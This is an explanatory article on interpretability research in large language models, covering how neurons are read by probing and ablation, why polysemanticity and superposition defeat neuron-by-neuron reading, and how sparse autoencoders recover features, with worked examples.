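# Sparse autoencoders and the limits of reading large language models neuron by neuron

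## What are neurons in a language model, and how do researchers read them?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Engineers write the arithmetic that the network performs, but an automatic training process sets the billions of numbers (the weights) used in it, adjusting them little by little to improve the predictions. So a researcher can record every number inside a model while it answers a question and still not know why it gave that answer. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to taking a finished program apart to recover readable source code.

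A model's answers may not reveal what produced them, so reading them is no substitute for looking inside the model. OpenAI gives biased rules of thumb and deception as examples of problems that might be hard to detect from outputs alone. In a more innocent case, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas will probably reply "Austin" whether it first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or merely learned a link between the two city names in training.

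A neuron is a unit inside a neural network that outputs a single number. Researchers first interpreted deep networks through their neurons, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) recount in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and early work found neurons that corresponded closely to recognisable concepts.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and the splits can be odd. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Harvard", which is one token after a space but otherwise splits into "Har" and "vard".

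The model first swaps each token for a vector, meaning a list of numbers. In small models the list has hundreds of entries and in large ones it can have tens of thousands. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. The model then passes the stream through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). If $r^{(i)}$ is the stream after layer $i$, and $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are the outputs of that layer's two blocks, then

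$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}.$$

After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, called a logit, and the model turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Attention moves information from one token to another. In "The secretaries near the cars", the next verb has to be plural because of "secretaries", and only attention can carry that information forward to where the model predicts the verb. The MLP block processes each token's vector separately, including any information attention has already added to it. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020).

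The neurons in a language model are the hidden units of its MLP blocks. Each block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. In Pythia, a family of open models that researchers often use for this kind of study, the 70-million-parameter model has about 12,000 neurons and the 6.9-billion-parameter model has about 524,000.

### What one neuron computes

Each neuron has a set of input weights $w$, a constant $b$ and an output vector $v$, all of which stay fixed once training ends. Given the stream vector $x$ (which the model rescales first), the neuron computes its activation $a$ and adds a multiple of $v$ to the stream:

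$$a = f(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \text{contribution} = a\,v.$$

The dot product $w \cdot x$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results, so it is large when $x$ resembles the pattern in $w$. The function $f$ is a nonlinearity. The simplest, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Suppose, in a three-dimensional example, that a neuron has $w = (1, -1, 3)$, $b = 0$ and $v = (0, 0, 5)$. For $x = (2, 1, 0)$, the dot product is $2 - 1 + 0 = 1$, so the activation is 1 and the neuron adds $(0, 0, 5)$ to the stream. For $x = (1, 2, 0)$, the dot product is $-1$, which ReLU sets to zero, so the neuron adds nothing.

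The output vector $v$ is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions across the entries of a vector, which a given activation can contain more or less of. A ReLU neuron can only push the stream along its one direction, by a larger or smaller amount. Geva and colleagues therefore describe the input weights as a key and the output vector as a value, as in a lookup table. The block's output is the sum of all its values, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. In the 16-layer model they studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, so each block's output combined hundreds of values.

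There is no reason to expect individual entries of the residual stream to be meaningful, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. The MLP's hidden layer can't be rotated this way, because $f$ acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the results. That makes it more likely that each neuron has a meaning of its own, as Gurnee and colleagues put it, but doesn't guarantee it.

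Most current models use a slightly more complicated neuron. *Prox* (2026), a paper on sparse activations, lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models with a gated design known as SwiGLU. A gated neuron reads the stream twice, through two sets of input weights, and multiplies the results. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write its contribution as

$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}},$$

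where Swish is a smoothed ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. The practical difference is that either factor can be positive or negative, so a gated neuron can push strongly forwards or backwards along its direction.

### Reading a neuron by hand

The traditional way to find out what a neuron does is to run the model over a large body of writing, collect the passages on which the neuron's activation is highest, and look for what they share. Geva and colleagues did this for 160 neurons picked at random from a model with 65,536. For each neuron, a graduate student in language processing read the top 25 passages and noted every pattern that occurred in at least three of them. One neuron's passages all ended in "substitutes", and another's were about television shows. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average.

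A pattern in 25 passages is only a guess, so researchers then test it on text they didn't use to form it. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) examines neuron 669 in layer 3 of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Quirke's team had a guess before they chose the neuron, because Gurnee and colleagues had already found neurons in the Pythia models that respond to one particular language. The team therefore looked for the neuron that best separates German from English.

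Their test was a probe, which is a simple classifier that tries to detect some property of the text from a model's activations. This one was about as simple as a probe can be: it saw the activation of a single neuron and learned a threshold above which to answer "German". The team collected 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English, fitted the threshold on 16,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. Neuron 669 reached an F1 score of 0.97. (F1 combines the share of "German" verdicts that were right with the share of the German that the probe caught, and 1 is perfect.)

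The neuron responds to German text, but the model may not use that information. To find out, researchers switch the neuron off, which they call ablation. The crude method is to set its activation to zero, but this can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so many researchers set it to an average value instead. Quirke and colleagues fixed neuron 669 at its average on English text and gave the model German to read. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by more than 10%, a large increase for one neuron out of 12,000.

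The ablation matters because a neuron can score well on a probe without the model depending on it. At some point in training, 229 neurons in this small model reached an F1 of at least 0.85 on the same German test. Removing most of them, one at a time, made no noticeable difference to the loss on either language. Even neuron 669 could detect German well before the model depended on it. Its F1 was 0.9 by the 13th saved snapshot of training, yet removing it at the 20th raised the loss by only 0.4%. The effect of ablation also varies with model size. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated French neurons, the loss on French text rose by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the one with 6.9 billion.

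Researchers can also check how a neuron affects the model's output. Its output vector is fixed, so they can multiply it by the matrix that produces the final token scores to see which tokens the neuron makes more likely. Neuron 669 strongly boosts common German tokens and barely boosts common English ones, which is consistent with the earlier evidence.

In GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, the texts that activate one neuron closely match the word it promotes. *We found an neuron in GPT-2* describes a search for what makes the model write "an" rather than "a". The researchers took a sentence about picking fruit from an apple tree, changed "apple" to "lemon", and then restored the original activations one neuron at a time. Restoring a single neuron recovered half of the model's lost preference for "an". In the 20 texts that activated this neuron most, the next word was "an". Across about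 10 million tokens, "an" became the top prediction more often as the neuron's activation rose, and at the highest levels it always was. The neuron's output vector also matched "an" better than any other neuron's did. The researchers' next candidate, a "though" neuron, also predicted "however".

Gated neurons are harder to read by hand, and tools built for the older kind can miss what they mainly do. Gerstner and Schütze looked at a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model, whose output vector closely matches the word "again". When the gate and the second factor were both positive, the neuron's strongest activations showed no obvious pattern. When the gate was positive and the second factor negative, which happened 67.7% of the time, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The strongest activations were related to "again" only when both factors were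 negative, which happened on 17% of tokens, for instance after "once". Two negatives multiply to a positive, so the neuron raises the probability of "again" in these cases. A researcher who looked only at the largest activations overall would have missed them.

### Features, circuits and steering

Researchers call "German text" a feature, but the word has no settled definition. Gurnee and colleagues use it for a property of the input that most people would recognise, while *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a concept that the model might use in its internal reasoning. These definitions can cover different things, since a model might rely on properties that nobody has a word for. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A feature is easier to read if its direction coincides with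 a single neuron.

A neuron that responds to one feature is monosemantic, and the German neuron is among the closest examples. A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. One in an early layer of the same Pythia model fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other word sequences. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has neurons. Whether a neuron is monosemantic depends on what one counts as a single concept, as Tigges and colleagues point out. Gurnee and colleagues' French neuron, for example, also fires on French names in text that isn't French, so it could be described as responding to two things or to one slightly broader thing.

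Neurons also work together in circuits, which are small sets of connected components that jointly produce some behaviour. Neuron 669, the German neuron, belongs to one. Quirke and colleagues found neurons in later layers that recognise the beginning of a common German word sequence and predict the rest, but only if neuron 669 is active. Ablating neuron 669 more than doubled the model's loss on a selection of three-token German sequences. The team had picked sequences that depend heavily on the neuron, so the increase shows that the circuit exists but doesn't measure how much the model relies on it for German overall.

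The last tool is steering, in which a researcher strengthens, weakens or reverses a signal, rather than removing it as in ablation, and watches how the output changes. Neuron 669's output vector suggests that turning the neuron up in the middle of an English sentence would make German words more likely.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used circuits and steering together on the Dallas question. They estimated how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from Meta, contributed to the answer "Austin", and kept the 257 that contributed most. With the help of machine-written descriptions they then picked out 23 neurons with especially clear roles and sorted them into six groups. One group responded to Dallas, another to Texas, and a third pushed the model towards naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the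 model still named a state capital, but the capital of a different state. That is hard to explain if the model had only linked "Dallas" to "Austin", and it is decent evidence that "Texas" is a real step on the way to the answer. (Steering the group for the general idea of a state did not change the model's top answer, so the labels don't all hold up equally well.)

They also steered a single neuron from the "say a capital" group across 50 such questions, scaling its activation to between zero and twice its normal value. In most cases, this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state. But tracing one short factual question took 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

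## Why does reading neurons by hand fail on large models?

The German neuron was an easy case because Quirke and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and the neuron they found responds to something close to one thing. A researcher who tried to read a whole large model this way would face three separate problems. The first is that the model has too many neurons, and this is the only problem that faster reading would solve. The second is that many of the neurons seem to have no single meaning. The third is that a complete list of meanings would still leave out how the neurons work together.

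### The number of neurons

A model's neuron count is its number of layers multiplied by the number of neurons in each MLP block. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons according to *Neuropsychology of AI* (2024), for a total of 307,200. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers of 14,336 neurons for Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, for a total of 458,752. The 405-billion-parameter model has 126 layers of 53,248 neurons, or about 6.7 million.

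Many of the largest open models are now mixtures of experts, in which a layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, has 60 such layers. Each layer has 384 experts to choose from and one more that every token passes through, with 2,048 neurons per expert (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2*, 2025). The model therefore has about 47 million of these neurons. The same calculation gives 72 million for the largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and about 254 million for the configuration listed on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page.

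The table shows how long one person would need to read each model at ten minutes a neuron, in working years of 2,000 hours.

| Model | Parameters | Neurons | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 307,200 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 458,752 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 2.3 million | 190 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 6.7 million | 560 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 47 million | 3,900 |
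| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 72 million | 6,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 254 million | 21,000 |

None of these models has a billion neurons. The common phrase "billions of neurons" confuses neurons with parameters. Each neuron has thousands of parameters. In GPT-2 XL, a neuron has 1,600 input weights and 1,600 output weights, so the neurons account for about 980 million of the model's 1.5 billion parameters. A neuron in the 405B Llama has three sets of 16,384 weights because it is gated. Parameters therefore grow much faster than neurons. The 405B model has 270 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but only 22 times as many neurons.

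The ten minutes per neuron is an assumption, and probably too low. A researcher could read the 25 top passages and write down a guess in that time, but not run the probes and ablations that made the interpretation of the German neuron convincing. Mixture-of-experts models also require more text. Kimi K2 sends each token to 8 of its 384 experts, so a typical expert processes one token in 48, and a researcher needs about 48 times as much text to observe its neurons on the same number of tokens.

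Reading every neuron was once a sensible plan. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has around 10,000 neurons, which the online journal Distill described in 2020 as a scale "a group effort could attack". At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in ten months. The largest Llama would take one person 560 years, or 560 people one year. A rich company could pay for that if it badly wanted the result, though it would have to start again with the next model. Reading so many neurons by hand is expensive, but the number of neurons doesn't make the readings wrong.

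### Neurons with several meanings

InceptionV1 also contains the best-known example of a neuron with no single meaning. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers can see what a neuron responds to by adjusting an image bit by bit until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. For this neuron, the method produced cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shape common to cats and cars.

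A slightly broader label was enough for the French neuron, but no sensible label fits the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. A researcher can't tell from its activation which of the two the model has detected. Switching the neuron off to study how the model processes text about cats would also disrupt how it processes text about cars.

Olah and colleagues thought that most neurons in image models were understandable. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that neurons with one clean meaning seemed to be rare in large language models. Cammarata argues in a 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that researchers misread the early evidence for neurons with mixed meanings.

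A reader who looks at sentences from only one collection of text can also miss that a unit has several meanings. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, an older language model from Google, and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given unit. For unit 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were all questions about the meaning of a song. In the Wikipedia collection, the same unit's top sentences began with dates and reported events such as an air battle in 1940, and in a collection of novels they described characters handling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Across the four collections, the units averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

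The team also asked annotators to look for patterns without telling them how it had chosen the sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of cases when the sentences came from a single unit, and in 82% when they came from a random direction, which mixes all the units in arbitrary proportions. They found one in only 14% of cases when the sentences were drawn at random. So a random direction, which nobody would expect to mean anything, looked as meaningful as a single unit.

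Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of this to how BERT represents sentences. It gives similar sentences similar vectors, and sentences from each collection occupy their own region. The ten sentences in a collection that lie furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together, and so resemble each other. Human judgment also contributes, since one annotator found about three times as many patterns per direction as another.

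These units were the 768 entries of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a special marker token, which stands for the whole sentence. They are much closer to the residual stream than to the neurons discussed so far, and we never had a good reason to expect individual entries there to be meaningful. The result is therefore weak evidence about how many MLP neurons are mixed, but much better evidence about the method, because it shows that a unit's top passages can look tidy even when the unit has no single meaning.

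Reading each neuron on varied text is an obvious precaution. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses a mixed collection of text for this reason. It also studies neurons that promote one particular next token, like the "an" neuron, which are more likely to behave the same way on all kinds of text. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text. Varied text can also only help a researcher notice that a neuron is mixed, and the researcher still has no label for it.

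### Superposition

The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to each other, but if the directions only need to be nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with $m$. If a model used this to pack in extra features, most of its neurons would have to help represent several. Training could also produce mixed neurons without superposition, because features might not line up with neurons even in a model with enough neurons for all of them.

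Elhage and colleagues tested whether training can produce this arrangement in networks small enough to understand completely. They didn't use text. They made up lists of $n$ numbers, each standing for a feature, and set each number to zero with probability $S$ (the sparsity) and otherwise to a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list $x$ into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers and then rebuild it:

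$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the network's direction for one feature. Training adjusted $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with errors on some features weighted more heavily than others because not every feature is equally useful.

In the simplest experiment, the network had five features and two dimensions. When every feature was always active ($S = 0$), it represented only the two most important features, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never represented more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

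Sparsity matters because two features can share one dimension without error as long as they are not active at the same time. Suppose the network stores them in opposite directions, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$, and reads them back as $x_1' = \text{ReLU}(h)$ and $x_2' = \text{ReLU}(-h)$. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.8, then $h = 0.8$ and the network correctly recovers 0.8 and 0. If the second is also active, with a value of 0.6, then $h = 0.2$ and the network recovers 0.2 and 0, both of which are wrong.

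Let $p = 1 - S$ be the chance that a feature is active, and let both features matter equally. The expected error from sharing is then

$$\frac{p^2}{3},$$

because both features are active with probability $p^2$. The alternative is to give the first feature the whole dimension and always guess the average for the second, and the expected error from that is

$$\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}.$$

Sharing is four times worse when both features are always active, but about nine times better when each is active 10% of the time. The two strategies perform equally well when each feature is active four sevenths of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained many networks on this two-feature problem, varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature, and found that the networks switched abruptly from one strategy to another.

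Features that overlap without being exact opposites interfere even when only one is active. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature with a value of 1 makes each of its two neighbours appear to have a value of 0.31. The two features on the far side appear negative, and the ReLU sets them to zero. A negative $b$ can remove the 0.31, but it subtracts the same amount from the true value. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, describes this as the general trade-off, in which the network suppresses small interference but also shrinks the true values.

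Features of language are plausibly sparse enough for this tradeoff to work. Most tokens have nothing to do with Martin Luther King, an example from Elhage and colleagues, so a direction for King could overlap with one for an equally rare subject and the two would rarely interfere with each other.

Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over from a toy model with five made-up features to a language model. The squeezed layer in these experiments has no nonlinearity, so it resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. In other toy networks, they did find neurons with one meaning alongside neurons with several. Storing features is also easier than computing with them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a theoretical result that, for certain families of sparse logical tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to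 store them. The exponential number of overlapping directions is therefore a poor guide to how many features a real model can use.

The toy networks show that ordinary training produces superposition when features are sparse and there are too few dimensions to give each one its own. If the same thing happens in language models, a mixed neuron would have no single meaning to find, however carefully someone studied it. The meaningful unit would be a direction spread over many neurons.

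### How neurons combine

Even if researchers had a correct label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the labels would not show which interactions between neurons matter. Each neuron could affect any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream, which gives about 46 billion pairs, though most of these effects are probably negligible.

A label based on top passages describes only the text that activates a neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The label "full stops" fits both roles. Similarly, nobody could deduce the German neuron's circuit from the label "German text".

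Attention adds to the difficulty, because a neuron's response may depend on information from an earlier token. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* pairs neurons that promote a particular token with attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block. Switching off the head paired with a neuron lowered the probability of the neuron's token, and the drop was larger on prompts where the head had been active. A list of neuron labels leaves out the heads, so it doesn't show this dependence.

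In image models, researchers have sometimes worked out these connections in full. Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves at different angles, and traced how the network builds these detectors from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers. They understood the mechanism well enough to set the weights by hand, and their handmade detectors behaved much like the originals. They could do this because the neurons at both ends of each connection had clear meanings, so the weight between them was meaningful too.

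Mixed neurons make the weights between neurons hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and a researcher can't examine any of them separately. A positive weight from the cat-and-car neuron to a later neuron could mean that the later neuron responds to cats, or to cars, or that it responds to one of them and other connections cancel out the other.

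### Why faster labelling is not enough

Reading neurons can be automated. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a description of every neuron in GPT-2, which would take one person 26 years of work at ten minutes per neuron. If the descriptions were good, this would solve the problem of having too many neurons to read by hand, or at least reduce it to the cost of computing.

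Automating the reading would not solve the other two problems. A machine that reads the top passages for the cat-and-car neuron sees the same mix of unrelated passages as a person does, and if all the passages come from Quora, it can produce the same illusion. A description of what activates a neuron also doesn't explain what later layers do with the result. OpenAI lists both among the limitations of its method.

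So researchers looked for better units to label, and they had some reason to think such units existed. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that small combinations of mixed neurons can pick out a concept cleanly. But Gurnee's team used probes, which find only concepts that somebody has already thought to look for. To read a model whose features are unknown, researchers needed a method that would find the combinations without a list of concepts.

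The superposition hypothesis suggests how such a method could work. In general, nobody can recover a long list of numbers from a shorter list computed from it, because many different long lists would produce the same short one. But recovery is often possible if almost all the numbers in the long list are zero, and mathematicians have studied how to do it in a field called compressed sensing. The sparsity that lets a model mix its features with little interference may therefore also let researchers separate them.

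## How does a sparse autoencoder find features?

Most researchers settled on the sparse autoencoder (SAE) for finding features. It is a second neural network that they train on the language model's activations. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, but researchers use its middle layer rather than its output. In an SAE, this layer has more units than the input has entries, but training keeps almost all of them at zero on any given token. Researchers call these units latents, and each is a candidate for a feature of the language model.

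### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let $x$ be the activation vector for one token at one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer or the neuron activations of one MLP block. The encoder turns $x$ into a longer list $z$, called the code, with one entry for each latent. The decoder turns the code back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

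In the simplest version, $f$ is a ReLU. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent, so the decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its activation and adds up the results. The full set of directions is the dictionary. A latent has input weights, a constant and an output vector, just like a neuron in an MLP block. The difference is in the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

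$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, which adds up the activations of all the latents. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, and a larger value means fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

Without the penalty, the network could copy its input, because it has more than enough latents to give each entry of $x$ its own. Researchers would ideally penalise the number of active latents, whose average per token they call L0. But that number is the same whether a latent's activation is 0.30 or 0.29, so the training procedure can't use it to work out which way to adjust the weights. The penalty uses the sum of the activations instead, because the sum falls when an activation gets smaller.

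### One training step

The best-known early method comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic. The team first ran a small language model on 40 million passages and stored the activation vectors of 250 tokens from each. They then shuffled these 10 billion vectors so that each batch would contain vectors from many kinds of text.

Each training step starts with a batch of 8,192 vectors. The encoder computes a code for each vector, the decoder rebuilds the vectors from the codes, and the training program calculates the average loss. The program then calculates how a small change in each of the autoencoder's weights would affect the loss, and adjusts them all slightly to lower it. The language model's weights stay fixed. Finally, the program rescales every latent's direction to length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve all its activations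 and double the length of its directions, which would halve the penalty without making the code sparser. Bricken's team repeated this step a million times and never used the same vector twice.

The autoencoder learns features without being given a list of concepts. For example, a direction comes to represent Arabic script only because having a latent for Arabic script lowers the loss. Researchers find out what the latent responds to after training, using the same tools they use on neurons.

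Some latents stop activating during training. A latent that is always zero has no effect on the loss, so ordinary updates can't make it activate again. Bricken's team checked for these dead latents at four points in the first 100,000 steps and reset each one to respond to an input that the autoencoder was rebuilding badly.

### A worked example

Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, in directions 120° apart:

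$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is $-0.5$. The autoencoder has one latent per feature and uses these directions as both its encoder and decoder weights, with a ReLU and no constants.

If the input is twice the first feature, then $x = (2, 0)$ and its dot products with the three directions are 2, $-1$ and $-1$. The ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the code is $(2, 0, 0)$, and the decoder rebuilds the input exactly. The autoencoder can recover three numbers from two here only because two of the three are zero.

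If the first two features are both present at strength 1, each of their latents gets 1 from its own feature and $-0.5$ from the other, so the code is $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and the decoder rebuilds the input at half its true strength.

| Features present | Input | Code | Rebuilt input |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, at strength 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Second, at strength 1 | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) |
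| Third, at strength 1 | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0, 0, 1) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| First and second, at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) |
| All three, at strength 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The method therefore needs few features to be active at once. In this example, it recovers one active feature perfectly and two at half strength, but three cancel out, leaving an input that no method could distinguish from one with no active features. Real activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, so their feature directions can overlap much less than the ones here, and a code can have dozens of active latents before interference becomes this bad.

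The example also shows why a coordinate read on its own looks polysemantic. The first coordinate responds to all three features. A value of $-0.5$ could mean the second feature or the third, and a value of 0.5 could mean the first feature at half strength or the first two together. By contrast, when a single feature is active, only its latent responds.

The penalty makes these three directions better than a plain copy. An autoencoder could copy any input here with four latents, one for the positive part and one for the negative part of each coordinate. Copying the second feature at strength 1 would then take activations of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37, while a latent that points along the feature needs an activation of only 1. The reconstruction is perfect either way, but the penalty is smaller with the single latent.

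A better code for the first two features together is $(1, 1, 0)$, which rebuilds the input exactly. The encoder does not find it because it computes every latent in a single pass, and no choice of encoder weights would give the right code for every feature alone and every pair. Slower algorithms search for the best code in several rounds. Bricken and colleagues tried some of these but chose the autoencoder, partly because it can handle very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model cannot read. An autoencoder has much the same form as an MLP block, so the features it can extract are probably closer to those the model can use.

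### The first tests on language models

Bricken's team had first tried to avoid the problem by training language models in which very few neurons were active at a time. This prevents superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings. The team explains why with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly but gives the other three tokens equal probability in the remaining contexts, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires in two contexts, the model gives two tokens equal probability in every context, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training favours the neuron with two meanings because its loss is lower.

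They therefore left the language model as it was and trained autoencoders on its activations. The model was a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 latents to 131,072, or 256 per neuron, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely. Of its latents, 168 never activated on 100 million tokens and another 292 activated on fewer than one token in a million. The team left both groups out of its analysis.

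One of the remaining latents responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were Arabic, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron matched this latent. The most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small part. The team also trained a second language model from a different random starting point, and found a latent in it whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the Arabic latent in the first model.

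The team chose the Arabic latent because it was easy to test, so it is weak evidence about the typical latent. To assess more typical ones, an annotator scored 412 samples from 162 neurons and latents without knowing which were which. Each sample came from one part of a unit's range, from barely active to fully active, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things can seem to respond to only one in the passages that activate it most. The annotator gave each sample up to 14 points, based on their confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted the text and the tokens that the unit promoted. They considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not even form a guess about it, while the median sample from a latent scored 12.

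This test was much stricter than the one by Geva's students, who read only top passages and found a pattern in every neuron. However, it relied on one annotator, who co-wrote the paper, and latents activate so much more rarely than neurons that the annotator may sometimes have recognised which were latents. Such recognition alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points on a 14-point scale.

The team also compared the trained model with a copy whose weights they had shuffled at random. An autoencoder will find some structure even in the shuffled copy, because the text itself has structure. Many of the latents from the shuffled model responded to a single token, and the team couldn't make sense of most of the others. Human ratings favoured the trained model, but machine-written descriptions scored higher on the shuffled one, because a latent that responds to one token is easy to describe.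 A high readability score is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects anything the model has learned.

The 4,096 latents also left some of the layer unexplained. When the team replaced the neuron activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's loss rose 21% as much as it would have if they had deleted the layer's output. With the largest dictionary, the figure was 5.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn against reading too much into such percentages, since they expect a long tail of rare features that account for less and less of the loss.

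*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) had reported similar results a few weeks earlier on models with several layers. The team worked mainly on the residual streams of two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Their encoder and decoder shared one set of weights, and a training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

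GPT-4 read passages that activated a latent and described what they had in common. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activations on other text, and the latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In the early layers, latents scored far higher than individual entries of the residual stream, random directions or directions from two standard statistical methods. By layer 4 they scored about the same as the better of the two methods, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. Scores also varied from latent to latent. The first five in one dictionary ranged from $-0.11$ (for "actions performed by a subject or object") to 0.57 (for the number 5).

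Cunningham's team also checked whether the latents affect what the model does. They gave the model unfinished sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so the next word should be "Bob". They then replaced the activations of some latents with those from a version of the sentence with another name, and measured how close the model's predictions came to its predictions for that version. Shifting the predictions by a given amount required replacing fewer latents than directions from principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most.

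Their reconstructions were fairly poor. When they replaced the residual stream after layer 2 of the smaller model with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between.) On MLP neurons they had what they call mixed success, because so many latents died that sometimes fewer were left than there were neurons.

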